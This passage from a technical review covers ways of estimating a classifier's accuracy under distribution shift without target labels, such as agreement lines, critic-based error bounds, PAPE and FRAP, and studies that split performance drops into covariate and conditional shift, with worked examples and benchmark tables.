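Two models' *agreement* is the share of inputs on which they make the same prediction, which an evaluator can measure without labels. Miller and colleagues had found that on many benchmarks, a model's target accuracy is almost a linear function of its source accuracy. The pattern is clearest on the probit scale, where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the agreement between pairs of neural networks follows almost the same line:

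Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b.

The evaluator fits a and b to the agreements, then uses them to convert source accuracy into target accuracy. For CIFAR-10.1, a re-creation of the CIFAR-10 test set, the fit to the agreements gave a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. An accuracy of 90% on the original test set has a probit value of 1.28, which the line maps to 0.89, or an estimated accuracy of 81.4% on CIFAR-10.1. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 80.6%.

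A more accurate version, ALine-D, also uses how often the model under evaluation agrees with other models on the target data. Each pair of models gives an equation for the average of their two unknown accuracies on the probit scale, and ALine-D solves the equations together by least squares. It requires at least three models, which can be snapshots from a single training run. With snapshots, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2, a re-creation of the ImageNet test set.

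ALine-D's average error was at most 2.1 points on seven of eight shifts with a clear linear pattern. It was 3.9 points on the eighth, CIFAR-10.2, where the agreement and accuracy lines differed significantly in slope. ATC's error was usually slightly larger, though it was slightly smaller on two of the eight shifts. ATC gave poor estimates for models with low target accuracy.

The pattern breaks down on Camelyon17 (images of cancer tissue) and iWildCam (wildlife photographs from camera traps). A line explained only 26% of the variation in target accuracy on Camelyon17, and 74% on iWildCam. It also explained only 23% and 42% of the variation in agreement between models, so an evaluator without labels would have had a warning. ALine-D's average error was about 5 points on both datasets, compared with 12 for ATC, although plain average confidence did slightly better on iWildCam. For random forests,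 nearest-neighbour classifiers and other models that are not neural networks, the accuracy and agreement lines don't match even when both relationships are linear.

The estimate can be wrong even when the linear fit is good, because the method assumes that the relation between the networks' agreement and their accuracy also holds on the target data. For example, if all the networks have learned to recognise boats by the water around them, they will make the same mistakes on photos of other objects on water. If users send many such photos, agreement will stay high while accuracy falls.

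### A bound from a hostile critic

An estimate that is close on average can still be too optimistic in a particular case. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, instead look for an upper bound on the target error. For a model f and any other classifier h, they define the *disagreement discrepancy*:

Δ(f, h) = (disagreement of f and h on the target) − (disagreement of f and h on the source).

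If h is the true labelling rule, disagreement with h is simply error, so the target error equals the source error plus Δ(f, h). The true rule is unknown on the target, so the evaluator trains a *critic*, a classifier that agrees with f on source inputs as often as possible and disagrees with it on target inputs as often as possible. The method assumes that the true rule has no larger a discrepancy than this critic. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

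target error ≤ source error + Δ(f, critic) + √((n_s + 4n_t) log(1/δ) / (2 n_s n_t)),

where the first two terms on the right are measurements on held-out samples of n_s source and n_t target inputs.

Suppose the best critic for the photograph classifier disagrees with it on 3% of test images and 25% of users' photos, a discrepancy of 22 points. With 1,000 test images, 4,000 users' photos and δ = 1%, the last term is 9.9 points, so the error is at most 10% + 22% + 9.9% = 41.9%. The true error is 22.5%, well below this bound.

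The critic must be simple, or it could disagree with f on the whole target and the bound would be useless. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear classifiers on the network's internal features or on its *logits*, the raw class scores before softmax. They argue that if every simple rule that fits the source implies that f has low target error, it is more likely that f's error is low than that the true rule is very complicated. This restriction replaces the assumption that source and target overlap, so the method can give useful bounds even when the two are easy to tell apart.

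Across 11 image data sets, the bound based on logits held for 98.9% of the shifts and was 15.0 points from the true error on average. The bound based on the full features always held but was 28.1 points off on average. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) was closer, at 6.7 points, but it underestimated the error in 70% of cases, by an average of 8.4 points.

These figures exclude networks with *domain-adversarial* training, which makes source and target features hard to distinguish. The critic then can't treat the two differently, and the bound held for only 75% of shifts. The method also fails under a conditional shift on familiar inputs. If the inputs stay the same and every label is swapped, any critic disagrees with f equally often on source and target, so the discrepancy is zero. With a source error of 10%, the bound stays near 10% while the true error is 90%.

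### Accounting for overlap

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, point out that the critic's training goals conflict where source and target overlap, because it must agree with the model on source inputs and disagree on similar target inputs. The resulting critic tends to be more pessimistic than necessary.

Overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD) trains a domain classifier to estimate the probability that an input came from the target distribution, then multiplies the disagreement loss on each target input by that probability. Target inputs that look like source inputs therefore have little influence on the loss, and the critic can agree with the model on them.

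On real data, with logits and without domain-adversarial training, ODD reduced the average distance between the bound and the true error from 15.3 to 11.9 points. However, the share of shifts for which the bound held fell from 98.9% to 93.4%, while the researchers' choice of δ = 1% meant it should have held at least 99% of the time. In simulations, ODD's gain over the original method grew with the amount of overlap.

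The theory behind ODD assumes that within the region of overlap, the model errs no more often on the target than on the source. A change in the mix of inputs can violate this assumption. In the photograph example, all the images lie in the overlap, yet the error rate rises from 10% to 22.5%. The probabilities reduce the problem in practice. With samples of equal size, a blurred photo has a 78% probability of coming from users, so the critic still gains by disagreeing on blurred photos. But the bound can be too low if the domain classifier overestimates the overlap.

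### Recalibrating confidence with importance weights

*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) introduces Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), which combines the model's confidence with reweighting. The method is designed for two-class models on tabular data. Three of the four authors work for NannyML, which develops software for monitoring deployed models.

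PAPE first estimates importance weights with a domain classifier. It then uses the weighted source examples to fit a function that converts the model's score into the probability of the positive class. Applying this function to the target scores gives the probability that each prediction is right, and the average of these probabilities is the estimated accuracy. For the photograph classifier whose confidence is always 90%, the weighted share of correct answers at that confidence is 77.5%, so PAPE corrects the average-confidence estimate from 90% to 77.5%. The error in PAPE's accuracy estimate is at most the calibration error that remains on the target.

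The same probabilities can be used to estimate measures other than accuracy. If the model labels ten people as positive and their recalibrated probabilities add up to seven, PAPE estimates seven true positives and three false positives. Such estimates are useful when one class is rare and accuracy is uninformative. Confidence methods designed to estimate accuracy can estimate these other measures poorly, but *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) finds that treating each class separately helps. On CIFAR-10 with synthetic shifts, this cut ATC's average error in estimating sensitivity and precision from 17.1 to 8.5 points.

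Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on five prediction tasks from United States census data, such as predicting income. For each state, they trained models on data from 2015, fitted the estimators on data from 2016, and estimated performance on blocks of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018, with 36,557 blocks in all. The table shows the average error divided by the standard error of the measure in a block of 2,000. AUROC measures how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones, and F1 combines precision and sensitivity.

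| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test score | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Recalibrated confidence without weights | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Reweighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Chance variation alone would give an error of about 0.82 standard errors for accuracy, so PAPE, at 0.97, left little room for improvement. Reweighting was only slightly worse, at 1.04. For a model with 80% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, so the two methods differed by about 0.06 points. More importantly, reweighting on the full inputs clearly beat ATC on these tables, whereas ATC beat reweighting on images when the weights were based on confidence alone.

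Like reweighting, PAPE assumes covariate shift and overlap. It calibrates the model's scores using source labels, so its accuracy estimate doesn't reflect a change in the relationship between inputs and labels that leaves the scores unchanged.

### A foundation model as a second opinion

Methods that use only the model's outputs estimate accuracy poorly when the model is confidently wrong. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, therefore add a second model trained on much broader data. Their method, FRAP, uses CLIP or SigLIP as the second model, either of which can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes.

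CLIP's raw scores give nearly equal probabilities to all classes, so FRAP first rescales them to match the evaluated model's probabilities on the target data as closely as possible. It then averages the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model, and measures how well the evaluated model's probabilities match this average. Finally, it applies a threshold to the resulting scores to estimate the error rate, as ATC does.

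Suppose the evaluated model gives "cat" a probability of 90% and "dog" 10%. If CLIP, after rescaling, gives "cat" 70%, the combined probability of "cat" is 81% and the image's score is 0.75. If CLIP instead gives "dog" 70%, the combined probability of "cat" is 64% and the score falls to 0.61, so the model's prediction is more likely to be counted as an error.

Across 18 combinations of data and shift, FRAP with CLIP misestimated accuracy by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 8.5 for ATC and 13.8 for reweighting. The next best method, at 6.7 points, was COTT, which compares the model's predicted probabilities with the class frequencies in the source data. FRAP with CLIP was the best method on six of the 18 combinations, and its largest gains were on CIFAR. On handwritten digits, its estimates were off by 12.4 points, while estimates based on average confidence were off by only 2.0.

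Much of the method's performance doesn't come from the information in CLIP's predictions. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP with random probabilities, the average error was 8.1 points, slightly lower than ATC's. Treating CLIP's predictions as the correct labels gave an error of 10.3 points. The rescaling step doesn't always help either, since SigLIP gave a lower error with a fixed scale (5.7 points) than with the learned one (7.3).

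ATC was also much less accurate in Li and colleagues' tests than in the original tests by Garg and colleagues. On natural shifts of CIFAR-10, the entropy version was off by 12.7 points, compared with 2.9 in the original tests. Li and colleagues included models from different stages of training, which may explain part of the difference, since ATC is known to do badly on weak models.

FRAP assumes that the combined predictions are a good substitute for the true labels on the target data. This assumption can fail when the labelling rule is specialised. If a factory starts to count hairline scratches as defects, CLIP has no information about the change, and both models may still classify the scratches as non-defects.

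Another approach is to learn from past evaluations. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) train an evaluator on many reference models whose accuracy under various shifts is known, so that it can assess a new model on unlabelled data. This assumes that the new shift affects accuracy much as the earlier ones did. Garg and colleagues had found this assumption risky for a simpler method, a regression from differences of confidence to accuracy that they fitted on familiar subpopulations and applied to new ones. Its average error was 13.3 points, compared with 10.2 for ATC, which used no labelled target data.

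### Choosing between outputs and weights

ATC needs the least, only the model's confidence on a labelled source sample and on the target inputs. Agreement needs several neural networks, the critic needs access to features or logits, and FRAP needs an outside model that can recognize the classes. None of these requires a density ratio, which is an advantage for images, although ODD does use a domain classifier. Reweighting needs only predictions from the model, but it also depends on good weights.

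For tabular data with few columns, the census results favor reweighting or PAPE over confidence alone. For images, the evidence favors ATC, agreement and FRAP, but those comparisons did not include strong reweighting methods. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports results 30% to 70% better than its baselines, especially when the shift raised the error most. The baselines included kernel mean matching only on the smaller data sets, because it was too slow for the others.

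Each approach can also work where the other fails. A fall in confidence may show that users' blurred photos are worse than the blurred photos in the test set, which weights based on blur alone would miss. Correct weights still work when the classifier is equally confident on every image. An evaluator can compute both estimates from the same data with little extra work. If one is 77% and the other 90%, at least one set of assumptions is wrong, and a small random sample of labelled photos can usually show which estimate is closer.

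## How much of a real performance drop is due to covariate shift?

Reweighting can't correct the part of an accuracy drop caused by conditional shift. Researchers can measure that part if they have labels from both source and target, but not from unlabelled data alone. Most who have measured it used tabular data, such as census records, where conditional shift usually accounts for most of a large drop.

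### Splitting a drop into parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, introduce a method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition). To isolate a change in labelling, it compares the model's loss on the same inputs under both labellings. This is possible only for inputs that occur in both distributions, so the method defines a *shared distribution* S of inputs, with density

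S(x) ∝ P(x)Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x)).

S(x) is large for inputs that are common in both distributions and zero for inputs missing from either. In the photograph example, clear images make up 80% of the source, 30% of the target and 58% of S.

Let μ_P(x) be the model's average loss on source examples with input x, and μ_Q(x) its average loss on target examples with that input. The increase in risk is then a telescoping sum, in which the intermediate averages cancel:

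R(f; Q) − R(f; P) =

(E_S[μ_P] − E_P[μ_P]) — covariate shift, from source to shared inputs

+ E_S[μ_Q − μ_P] — conditional shift

+ (E_Q[μ_Q] − E_S[μ_Q]) — covariate shift, from shared to target inputs.

E_S[μ_P] − E_P[μ_P] is large if the target has more of the inputs on which the model already did badly in the source. E_Q[μ_Q] − E_S[μ_Q] is large if the model does badly on inputs that are rare or absent in the source. Only E_S[μ_Q − μ_P] measures the effect of a change in labelling with the inputs held fixed.

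If the photograph classifier is right on only 60% of users' blurred images instead of 70%, its accuracy falls from 90% to 70.5%. DISDE attributes 5.4 points of this 19.5-point drop to the move from source to shared inputs, 4.2 to conditional shift, and 9.9 to the move from shared to target inputs.

Nobody can sample from S directly, but a domain classifier supplies weights that make either sample resemble it. Each source example gets a weight proportional to Q(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)), and each target example one proportional to P(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)). If the two samples are equally large, these are the classifier's probabilities that the input came from the other distribution. A blurred test image gets a weight of 0.78 and a clear one 0.27. Such weights can't exceed 1, so they avoid the huge values that a density ratio can take. If the samples differ in size, a source example's weight is

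c(x) / ((1 − α)c(x) + α(1 − c(x))),

where c(x) is the classifier's probability that x came from the target and α is the target's share of the pooled inputs. For a target example, 1 − c(x) replaces c(x) in the numerator. (The algorithm box in the paper sets α to the source's share, a misprint that gives wrong weights for samples of unequal size.)

The method needs some target labels because μ_Q is the model's loss on the target, which the inputs alone don't determine. Cai and colleagues intend it for developers who have enough target labels to score a model but too few to train a new one. The method also needs some overlap, and it works only for average losses, so it can't split a drop in a measure such as F1.

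The split depends on which distribution of inputs is used for the comparison. In the example, conditional shift lowers accuracy by ten points on blurred images and has no effect on clear ones. Its average effect is 2 points on the source's mix of images, 4.2 on the shared mix and 7 on the users' mix, so it could account for 10%, 21% or 36% of the same drop. The 7-point figure is also the error of the reweighted score. DISDE counts part of that error as covariate shift, because E_Q[μ_Q] − E_S[μ_Q] uses the target's labelling. Its conditional term can therefore be smaller than the error that remains after reweighting. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, though other definitions of S led them to similar conclusions.

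### Cases with a known or likely cause

Cai and colleagues first tested the method on shifts whose cause they knew. They trained random forests on 2018 census data to predict whether a person is employed. In one case, they trained the model on data from West Virginia that left out education, and its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. In two other cases, the target was the general population, but the training data contained only people aged 25 or under in one and too many of them in the other. They also examined satellite images, with those from before 2013 as the source and those from 2016 onwards as the target. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost to each part.

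| Model and shift | Source to shared inputs | Conditional shift | Shared to target inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Employment, only people up to 25 in the source | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Employment, too many people up to 25 in the source | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, domain-adversarial training | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

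Conditional shift accounts for about three-quarters of the drop between West Virginia and Maryland. Both covariate terms are within two standard errors of zero, so reweighting West Virginia's data would have done little to reduce the drop. When Cai and colleagues added education to the inputs and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

The age cases needed different remedies. In one, the source data included no one over 25, so the model needed new examples to learn about older people. Adding data from all ages raised its accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. In the other, the source data included some older people but too few, and reweighting the training data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

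For the satellite images, Cai and colleagues replaced the raw input X with the features each network had learned. Covariate shift accounted for almost all of the accuracy lost by the network with ordinary training. Domain-adversarial training reduced the covariate terms, as intended, but the relation between the features it produced and the labels was less stable, and the total drop hardly changed (7.0 points instead of 7.4). The images and their labels were the same for both networks, so whether a shift counts as covariate or conditional depends on the representation as well as the data.

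### WhyShift: large drops in tabular data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied DISDE to many real shifts. Their benchmark, WhyShift, originally used five data sets from the United States census and from records of road accidents and taxi trips. For each source, they took the best-performing version of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and used DISDE to split its drop in accuracy on the target. They also fitted a straight line to predict target accuracy from source accuracy across 22 training methods, each with many settings. The last column gives the share of variation in target accuracy that this line explains.

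| Task | Source and target | Drop in points | Conditional share | Variation explained by a line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 19% |
| Income | California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 50% |
| Residential mobility | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 37% |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 51% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 38% |
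| Road accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 4% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 75% |
| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 84% |

Covariate shift lowered the income model's performance by only about 1.1 points in Puerto Rico, but it accounts for about 5.6 of the 6.4 points lost between 2010 and 2017. Liu and colleagues created the shift from younger to older people artificially, by resampling California's data, because covariate shift was prominent in so few of the natural cases.

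The 2023 paper's introduction attributes 80% of the drops larger than 8 points mainly to conditional shift. The paper later reports that conditional shift caused more than half of the drop in 87.2% of source-target pairs, and more than 60% of the drop in 70.2% of pairs. It gives 169 as both the total number of pairs in its main settings and the number with drops above 8 points, so it is unclear how many pairs the percentages cover.

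A revision from August 2025 extends the study to eight data sets, 172 source-target pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 model configurations. Liu and colleagues again found that conditional shifts were the most common kind. Methods designed to be robust to distribution shift did no better than ordinary ones. Many of these methods train a model for the worst case among distributions close to the source. Under a conditional shift, there may be no single model that is best on both the source and the target.

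This is strong evidence that conditional shift is common in such data, but the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Each of the seven main settings in the 2023 version pairs one source with several possible targets, so many pairs share a source and are not independent. Most compare places, mainly American states, whereas a deployed model often faces a change over time in one place. The cut-off also matters, because the change from 2010 to 2017, the only natural case in the table where covariate shift dominated, falls below 8 points.

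The last column of the table also matters for methods that estimate accuracy from the agreement between models, because they assume that source and target accuracy are linearly related. A line fitted well when covariate shift dominated, but usually fitted poorly when conditional shift dominated.

### Why missing features cause conditional shift

Liu and colleagues suggest that tabular data have so much conditional shift because important features are missing. If u is a feature that the data don't record, then

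P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, u) P(u | x), summed over the values of u.

P(y | x) can therefore change even if the label depends on x and u in the same way everywhere, because people with the same recorded features may differ in u.

Suppose that among 40-year-olds in two states, 80% of those with a degree are employed, compared with 40% of those without. In the source state 20% have a degree, so 48% are employed. In the target state 50% have a degree, so 60% are employed. A model whose only input is age predicts "not employed" for all of them, which is right for 52% in the source state and 40% in the target state. The employment rate at the same age differs between the states, which is a conditional shift, so weighting by age cannot correct for it.

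If the data include education, the model can predict "employed" for graduates and "not employed" for everyone else. It is then right for 64% of people in the source state and 70% in the target state. The difference between the states is now pure covariate shift, so weighting the source data by education would raise the source score to exactly 70%.

Adding English proficiency to the inputs had a similar effect in Puerto Rico, raising the income model's accuracy from 71.4% to 79.7% and reducing its drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. In California, accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, so developers who chose features by their effect on accuracy there would have seen almost no reason to keep this one.

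Liu and colleagues look for missing features by finding the inputs where labelling differs most between source and target. They train one model on source data and another on target data, weighting both samples to resemble the shared distribution, and then fit a small decision tree to the difference between the two models' predictions. For California and Puerto Rico, the tree picked out college-educated people in management, business and education. This step requires target labels, and someone who knows the subject has to work out which missing feature could explain the difference.

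A missing feature often affects the recorded ones too. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) shows that if a hidden variable influences both the inputs and the label, a change in its distribution can change P(x), P(y) and P(y | x) together. An evaluator who detects covariate shift therefore has some reason to suspect a conditional shift as well. The paper also explains that features that don't cause the label can be useful because they may carry information about the hidden variable. It cites an earlier study of 16 tabular data sets in which models that used every available feature outperformed models restricted to likely causes, on both source and target data.

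If the missing feature is unknown or too expensive to collect, a few target labels may help. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote table rows as text and used a language model to convert them into numerical vectors, hoping the model's general knowledge would make up for missing variables. Across 7,650 source-target pairs, training on these vectors alone improved robustness only inconsistently, but the models adapted well when given as few as 32 labelled target examples.

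More powerful models have the same problem. TabPFN v2 is a neural network pretrained on many synthetic tables. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested it on data from existing benchmarks, including WhyShift, in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*. They recommend it for small, balanced data sets under covariate shift, but its accuracy fell substantially under conditional shift.

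### Images, text and other kinds of data

Liu and colleagues expect strong conditional shifts to be less common for images and text. A photograph of a cat usually contains everything needed to label it, and annotators normally choose the label by looking at the photograph. A census record leaves out much of what determines a person's income. The satellite image results are consistent with this explanation, since the ordinary network's conditional term was within half a point of zero.

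However, that is one data set, and the explanation depends on where the labels come from. If radiologists label X-rays by looking at them, the image contains most of the information they use. But if the labels come from later biopsies, two patients with identical X-rays can have different labels, and how often this happens may vary between hospitals.

### TableShift: drops without a diagnosis

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, cover a wider range of tasks but don't try to separate the kinds of shift. They assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from finance, education, public policy, health care and voting, and kept only tasks where a well-tuned model's accuracy dropped by a statistically significant amount. The drops ranged from 1.25 points, for predicting income in a new region, to 34.49 points, for predicting whether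 students at new schools will answer the next question correctly. None of the 19 training methods consistently beat the standard ones. Some methods for handling shifts reduced the drop, but they also had lower accuracy on the source data.

The drop was closely related to the change in class frequencies, which together with source accuracy explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy across tasks and models. We can't tell from this relationship which kind of shift caused the drop, because class frequencies can also change under covariate shift, for instance if cats are more common in blurred images and blurred images become more common. The methods designed for label shift didn't remove the drop.

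TableShift also reports a linear relation between source and target accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81, whereas WhyShift found that the relation often did not hold. The two results are compatible. TableShift's correlation pools 15 tasks, so it partly reflects that some tasks are easier than others on both source and target data. WhyShift compared models on one source-target pair at a time, which is closer to what a developer does when choosing between models.

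### Replicated experiments

Better evidence on whether adjusting for covariates works comes from experiments repeated in many laboratories. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analysed 680 studies at 65 sites, which tested 25 hypotheses in psychology and related fields. The studies usually estimated the average effect of a treatment rather than a model's accuracy, but the problem is the same. A researcher knows the outcomes at one site and only the participants' characteristics at another, and wants to predict the result at the second.

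The studies came from two projects, Many Labs 1 and the Pipeline project. Within each project, the laboratories followed the same procedures as closely as they could. Laboratories volunteered for Many Labs 1. The Pipeline project's organisers invited laboratories whose participants they expected to show the original effects, so differences between its sites should have been small.

Jin and colleagues adjusted each site's result for characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political views. They used a doubly robust estimator and entropy balancing, which weights participants so that their average characteristics match those at the target site. They then computed intervals that should have contained the target site's result 95% of the time if covariate shift were the only difference, but the intervals contained it less often. Sometimes they did worse than intervals that ignored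 the shift, because they understated the uncertainty remaining after the adjustment. The adjustment did not reliably bring the estimates closer to the target site's result. Jin and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of welfare-to-work experiments, *Is It Who You Are or Where You Are?*, in which changes in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

The measured covariate shift was still useful as a guide to the size of the conditional shift. Let φ be the quantity whose average gives the result, and φ_P(x) its expected value at the source for a person with characteristics x. The two measures are

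conditional shift = |E_Q[φ − φ_P(X)]| / sd_P(φ − φ_P(X))

covariate shift = √(average over characteristics of (E_Q[X_l] − E_P[X_l])² / Var_P(X_l)).

The measures of conditional shift and covariate shift are both in units of standard deviations. The conditional measure is the average amount by which target outcomes differ from predictions based on the source data, relative to the spread of the prediction errors at the source. The covariate measure is the typical difference in the participants' average characteristics. In most comparisons between sites, the conditional shift was smaller than the covariate shift.

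This is consistent with the failure of adjustment. Suppose the characteristics explain only 4% of the variance in outcomes, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. The predictable part then has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the rest has one of 0.98. A covariate shift of 0.2 changes the average outcome by about 0.04, while a conditional shift half that size changes it by about 0.10. The conditional shift has more than twice the effect because it acts on the unexplained part of the outcome, which varies much more.

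Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, random changes make each type of participant slightly more or less common. These changes affect recorded and unrecorded characteristics alike, so differences in age and education indicate how large the other differences are likely to be. They used this to build a wider interval,

adjusted estimate ± (covariate shift) × sd_P(φ − φ_P(X)),

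which contained the target result about 95% of the time for most hypotheses. These intervals were much narrower than intervals that allow for the worst possible conditional shift.

The formula applies to any average, so φ could be a model's loss, although the experiments didn't test that use. If the share of blurred photographs rose only from 20% to 25%, the corrected accuracy would be 88.75%, and the interval would extend about 3.5 points on either side. For the rise to 70%, the corrected accuracy would be 77.5%, and the interval would extend 35 points on either side, which is too wide to be useful.

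Jin and colleagues limit their conclusion to settings like these replication projects, where researchers try to keep everything the same and the remaining differences are accidental. Their counterexample is a pair of studies, one that recruits university students and another that recruits only middle-aged people. A company that launches its product in a new country makes a similarly deliberate change, so a small shift in the recorded features would not guarantee a small conditional shift. Also, because nobody knows the true effects, the evaluation concerned intervals for the estimates at each site, and some of these intervals were wider than necessary.

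### Conditional shift without overlap

All these measurements compare outcomes for similar inputs in source and target. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the usual definition of conditional shift fails when some target inputs never occur in the source. If every source image shows a scene in daylight, for example, one could set the source probability P(cat | night image) to 0 or 1 without changing the source distribution. The average difference between P(y | x) and the target's Q(y | x) over night images can then take almost any value, so the amount of change in labelling there is not well defined. DISDE avoids the problem by comparing outcomes only on the shared distribution, which doesn't exist if source and target have no inputs in common.

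Chen and Xia instead compare the labels of nearby inputs. They use *optimal transport*, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another when the cost of moving probability is the distance it travels. The result is a plan γ* that pairs source inputs x_S with target inputs x_T, mostly close ones. A small penalty, with strength β, favours plans that spread the pairs out and guarantees that only one plan is best. The covariate shift is the plan's total cost, including the penalty, and the conditional shift is

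E_γ*[ W₁(P(y | x_S), Q(y | x_T)) ],

where W₁ is the transport distance between the two label distributions. For a label with two classes, it is the difference between their probabilities of the same class.

Suppose half of the daytime images and half of the night images show indoor scenes, and the rest show outdoor scenes. If a change of light and a change of scene each count as a distance of 1, the optimal plan pairs indoor with indoor and outdoor with outdoor. Ignoring the penalty, the covariate shift is 1. If cats appear in 60% of indoor images by day and 70% at night, and in 10% of outdoor images by day and 30% at night, the differences are 0.10 and 0.20, and the conditional shift is their average, 0.15. Measuring the conditional shift requires labels from both distributions, and the result depends on the choice of distance.

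Chen and Xia prove that the target risk exceeds the source risk by at most a multiple of the covariate shift plus a multiple of the conditional shift. The multiples depend on how quickly the model's output changes with the input and how quickly the loss changes with the output and the label. The bound holds for classification and regression, even when the input doesn't fully determine the label.

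However, the measure can be positive even when the covariate shift assumption holds exactly, so it doesn't test that assumption. Suppose cats appear in 40% of clear photographs and 60% of blurred ones, both in the test set and among users' photographs. If the share of clear photographs falls from 80% in the test set to 30% among users, the optimal plan pairs half of the source photographs, all of them clear, with blurred photographs from users. The label probabilities in those pairs differ by 0.20, so the conditional shift is 0.10. Yet P(y | x) hasn't changed, and reweighting would still correct the score exactly.

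## How have correction and detection done on realistic data?

In many of the experiments that favour reweighting, the researchers created the shift themselves and knew that the relationship between inputs and labels had not changed. Nobody knows this about a real deployment, so several studies use naturally occurring shifts or withhold the target labels that a developer would not have.

### Reweighting without target labels for tuning

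*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 ways of adapting a model to unlabelled target data, using four simulated data sets and eight real ones. The real data sets supply 51 source-target pairs, drawn from images, text, tables and brain signals.

Most of these methods have settings, such as a kernel width. Earlier papers often chose the settings with target labels or did not explain their choice. Lalou and colleagues chose them with scores that need no target labels, and used the labels only to measure final accuracy on held-out data. (For each method, they reported the score that worked best on average across the real targets, so the results are still slightly optimistic.)

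Six of the methods correct for covariate shift by weighting the source examples before training a classifier on them. The table shows their accuracy, in per cent, on a simulated covariate shift with two features and two classes.

| Classifier | No weights | Kernel density weights | Kernel mean matching | Domain classifier weights | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80 | 88 | 84 | 55 | 91 |
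| Support vector machine | 88 | 88 | 89 | 85 | 92 |
| XGBoost | 89 | 88 | 87 | 68 | 89 |

Logistic regression can only draw a straight boundary, which doesn't fit these classes, and good weights recovered most of its lost accuracy. The other two classifiers can draw curved boundaries and gained almost nothing from good weights. The theory of misspecified models predicts this pattern. The domain classifier's weights lowered accuracy for all three.

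On the real data, five of the six weighting methods had an average accuracy of 64% to 65%. Models without any adaptation averaged 65%, and models trained on target labels reached 87%. The sixth method, which assumes that the inputs are normally distributed, averaged less than 40% on the real data, although it was the best of the six for logistic regression in the simulation, at 89%. The simulated inputs had two features, while the real ones had between 30 and 253.

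Poor tuning explains only part of this. Choosing the settings with target labels raised kernel mean matching from 57% to 66% on Amazon reviews, still below the unweighted model's 70%. Even with such tuning, no weighting method averaged more than about 66% across the eight data sets. Lalou and colleagues suspect that the source and target data overlap too little, especially for the images. They also found that tuning often selected settings that made the weights nearly equal.

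Another possible reason is that the same content had different feature values in source and target, which reweighting cannot correct. A simple method that shifts and rescales the source features to match the target averaged 71% accuracy. On newsgroup posts, it raised accuracy from 59% to 82%.

These results concern training, but the benchmark also tested importance-weighted accuracy on source data as one of the scores for choosing settings. This is the same corrected score that an evaluator would report. Its correlation with true target accuracy was 0.56, and when it was close to 100%, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

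*Circular validation* did better, with a correlation of 0.71. It adapts a model to the target, uses the predicted target labels to adapt back to the source, and checks how many source labels it recovers. Both correlations pool all the data sets, so they partly reflect differences in difficulty between data sets. Many of the scored models had also been adapted in some way, which makes this a harder test than scoring one fixed model.

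*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) added realistic unlabelled data to eight data sets with real shifts. It found that three other kinds of method also had only limited success: those that make source and target features similar, those that train on their own predicted labels, and those that learn features without labels. These methods don't weight the source examples, so the result is only indirect evidence about reweighting.

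Direct evidence across hospitals is scarce, since the eICU experiment of Ulichney and Coston could check its corrections only on simulated outcomes.

### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

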